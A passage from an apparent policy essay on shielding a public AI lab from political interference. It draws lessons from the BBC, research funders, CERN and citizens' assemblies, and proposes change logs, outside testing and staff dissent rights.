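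The BBC has a more reliable income, because British households that watch live television or use its streaming service must pay a licence fee. The fee raised £3.8 billion last year, according to City AM's *BBC charter review opens with trust broken and money running out*. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the BBC's royal charter lasts 11 years so that its renewal doesn't follow the five-year cycle of British elections.

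Ministers still have ways to put pressure on the BBC. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* lists three: renewing the charter, making appointments and setting the fee. In January 2022, the Conservative government froze the fee for two years, during which inflation rose above 11%. Richard Sharp, whom the government had chosen as the BBC's chairman when Boris Johnson was prime minister, resigned in 2023 after failing to disclose fully his part in arranging a loan for Johnson. Neither episode proves that ministers changed a programme. But *Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson*, a submission to parliament, cites a survey in which fewer than half of respondents believed the BBC was independent. It proposes a permanent charter, an independent body to set the fee, and an end to government control over board appointments.

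The BBC's current charter expires in December 2027. Advanced Television (2025) reports that the government has said it is considering its own role in appointments. Fewer people are paying the fee, and a committee of MPs warned in the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) that the BBC faces managed decline without change. A dedicated fee protects an institution only as long as people keep paying it. A public AI lab with a similar fee would face that problem from the start if most people preferred a company's chatbot.

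### Research funders

In Britain, the Haldane principle is meant to keep ministers out of decisions about individual grants. Ministers decide how much to spend and can set broad priorities, while experts choose the projects. A 2017 law requires ministers to "have regard" to the principle, which is weaker than forbidding them to interfere.

The Haldane principle has a narrow scope. In October 2023, for example, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, publicly complained to the national research funder about academics on one of its advisory groups, partly because of their social media posts about the war in Gaza. The funder suspended the group. An investigation cleared its members, and the government paid £15,000 in damages to one of them, Kate Sang. Donelan had put pressure on the funder, but she had arguably respected the principle because she hadn't vetoed a grant.

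Australia went further after ministers secretly vetoed research grants. Since July 2024, a board has approved most of the Australian Research Council's grants. The minister can still block a grant for reasons of security, defence or international relations, but has to tell parliament. Simon Birmingham's refusals of humanities projects would have been unlawful under this rule. But the minister appoints the board. The rule also hasn't been tested under a government that dislikes it, because the Coalition, which opposed the change, has been out of power ever since.

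### Labs that several states share

CERN spreads control among about 25 member states, so a new minister in one of them can't change its rules alone. Each state has one vote on CERN's council, and the founding treaty caps any member's share of the budget at 25%. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The treaty also bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

A member can still threaten to leave. If a member that paid 20% of the budget left, the lab would have to cut its spending by a fifth or ask the others to pay 25% more. That would hurt, but a national lab would close if it lost its only funder. CERN's members can also direct it together. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they openly decided to end CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, and the agreement expired in November 2024.

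CERN's good record is little evidence of how well an institution can keep political pressure off questions of values, because particle physics is not politically contested. The World Health Organization works on more contested subjects and has fared worse. Trump withdrew the United States, its largest funder, effective January 2026, and the organisation cut its planned budget by about a fifth. It survived, which a US government agency might not have done.

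In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) doubt that a research body like CERN could compete with AI companies. They propose that countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan share a company modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Its members would pool computing power and pre-training, and national bodies would then adapt the models to local languages and cultures. They recommend starting with "four labs, not twenty", and expect considerable political interest in the company's decisions.

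This plan would protect pre-training much better than post-training, which offers the quickest ways to change a model and would stay under national control. A Spanish minister would need to persuade several governments to change the shared training text, but might need to persuade only the head of the Spanish company to change the Spanish model. But the plan would make steering easier to detect. If the Spanish and Japanese models started from the same base, researchers could compare how each discussed both governments, and any difference would have to come from something the national bodies had done.

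### What a lab could copy

Each of these devices has a counterpart that an AI lab could adopt, and companies could adopt many of them too.

| Feature | Channel it mainly closes or narrows | Could a company adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for ten years or more | Money | Partly, if a founder or donor endows it |
| Staggered terms, with dismissal only for cause | Appointments | Yes, but a controlling owner could reverse it |
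| Several labs with separate funders | Money and appointments | Not alone, though competing companies have a similar effect |
| A published specification with a log of changes | Orders and rules | Yes, and some already publish a specification |
| Open training records | Control of publication | Yes, at the cost of trade secrets |
| Outside tests | Control of publication | Yes |
| Protection for staff who object | Orders and appointments | Yes, through contracts |

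None of these features does much about the market, and a company can't give up its customers.

Long-term funding is harder to arrange for AI than for broadcasting. In *Public Media 2028*, the broadcasting commentator Matt Deegan proposes a permanent £20 billion endowment for public-service news. If it could safely spend 4% a year, it would provide £800 million annually without anyone's approval, which could pay for a lot of journalism for decades. But the cost of training a frontier model has risen so quickly that a lab with a fixed income might soon have to ask ministers for more money, and they could attach conditions. A lab willing to stay somewhat behind the frontier would be much easier to insulate.

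Staggered terms did not protect the National Science Board from mass dismissal. In the United States, staggered terms would now need a legal form that survives the Slaughter ruling, such as a board where the government doesn't appoint most members. Having several labs is less legally fragile, but the labs also need separate funders.

A change log would have to cover system prompts, filters and raters' instructions as well as the specification. The law could also require seven days' notice before any change took effect, except in emergencies, which the lab would have to explain publicly. The chatbot on America.gov changed its answers on the day it launched. Under such a rule, any official who ordered that change would have had to announce it seven days before it took effect.

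The lab could also publish a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then check whether the public was using the version they had tested. Open training records would also let them look for the text or ratings behind a slanted answer, which wouldn't prevent a slant but would make it much harder to blame on chance.

Outside testers need their own money and the right to publish without the lab's consent. They should also choose their own questions, since British departments influenced evaluations most when the departments chose the questions. The lab shouldn't see all the questions in advance, or it could train the model to pass.

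Staff need a safe way to object before a change reaches users. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, so dissenters don't have to leak their disagreement. A lab's board could publish its members' votes on changes to the lab's specification, and engineers could have a right to add a signed objection to the log. Companies could do this too. A California law passed in 2025 protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks, but an employee who objected to political slant would usually have to rely on a contract or another law.

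Most disclosure rules don't depend on whether a president can dismiss the lab's head, so the Slaughter ruling leaves them largely intact. But disclosure didn't save American gun research, so a lab needs protected funding as well as open records.

### Who would an insulated lab answer to?

If no minister could give the lab orders, cut its budget or replace its head, the staff could put their own politics into the model and nobody could stop them. Roberts made a similar argument about agencies, writing that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". AI researchers are more highly educated than most of the public and concentrated in a few cities, so they could share a bias without noticing it.

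The danger is real, but it also exists at companies, whose staff already choose the values of the most widely used models and can't be dismissed by voters. A public lab could also limit its staff's discretion without giving a minister control of individual answers. As with the Bank of England, parliament could set the aims and require the lab's head to explain failures in public. It could keep a power to overrule the lab, provided that it published the order and the order expired unless parliament voted to keep it. The head could still be dismissed for cause, such as ignoring the law or secretly changing the model, but not because the model gave an accurate answer that embarrassed the president.

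A citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lot, could decide questions of value that parliament leaves open. Frazier and Reddie propose similar panels. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens heard from experts and campaigners on abortion over several months, then recommended ending the constitutional ban. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed.

The method can also work for AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. But Anthropic's researchers had to turn the public's statements into training instructions, which gave them a good deal of influence over the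 result.

Politicians can also ignore an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. To avoid this, a lab's founding law could require the board to adopt an assembly's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing. The law would also need to bar ministers from choosing the assembly's questions and experts.

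A lab could let users decide some things for themselves, such as how blunt the model is or whether it offers moral advice, which would leave its staff with fewer values to impose on everyone. But most people keep the default settings, so whoever chooses those would still have considerable power. User choice also suits matters of taste much better than matters of fact. A model that let each user choose who won the 2020 election would satisfy nearly everyone but give millions of them a false answer.

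People who distrust the lab can use another model, unless the government requires the lab's model for services such as claiming a pension or filing a tax return. That requirement would make it much harder to justify a lab that no elected official can overrule.
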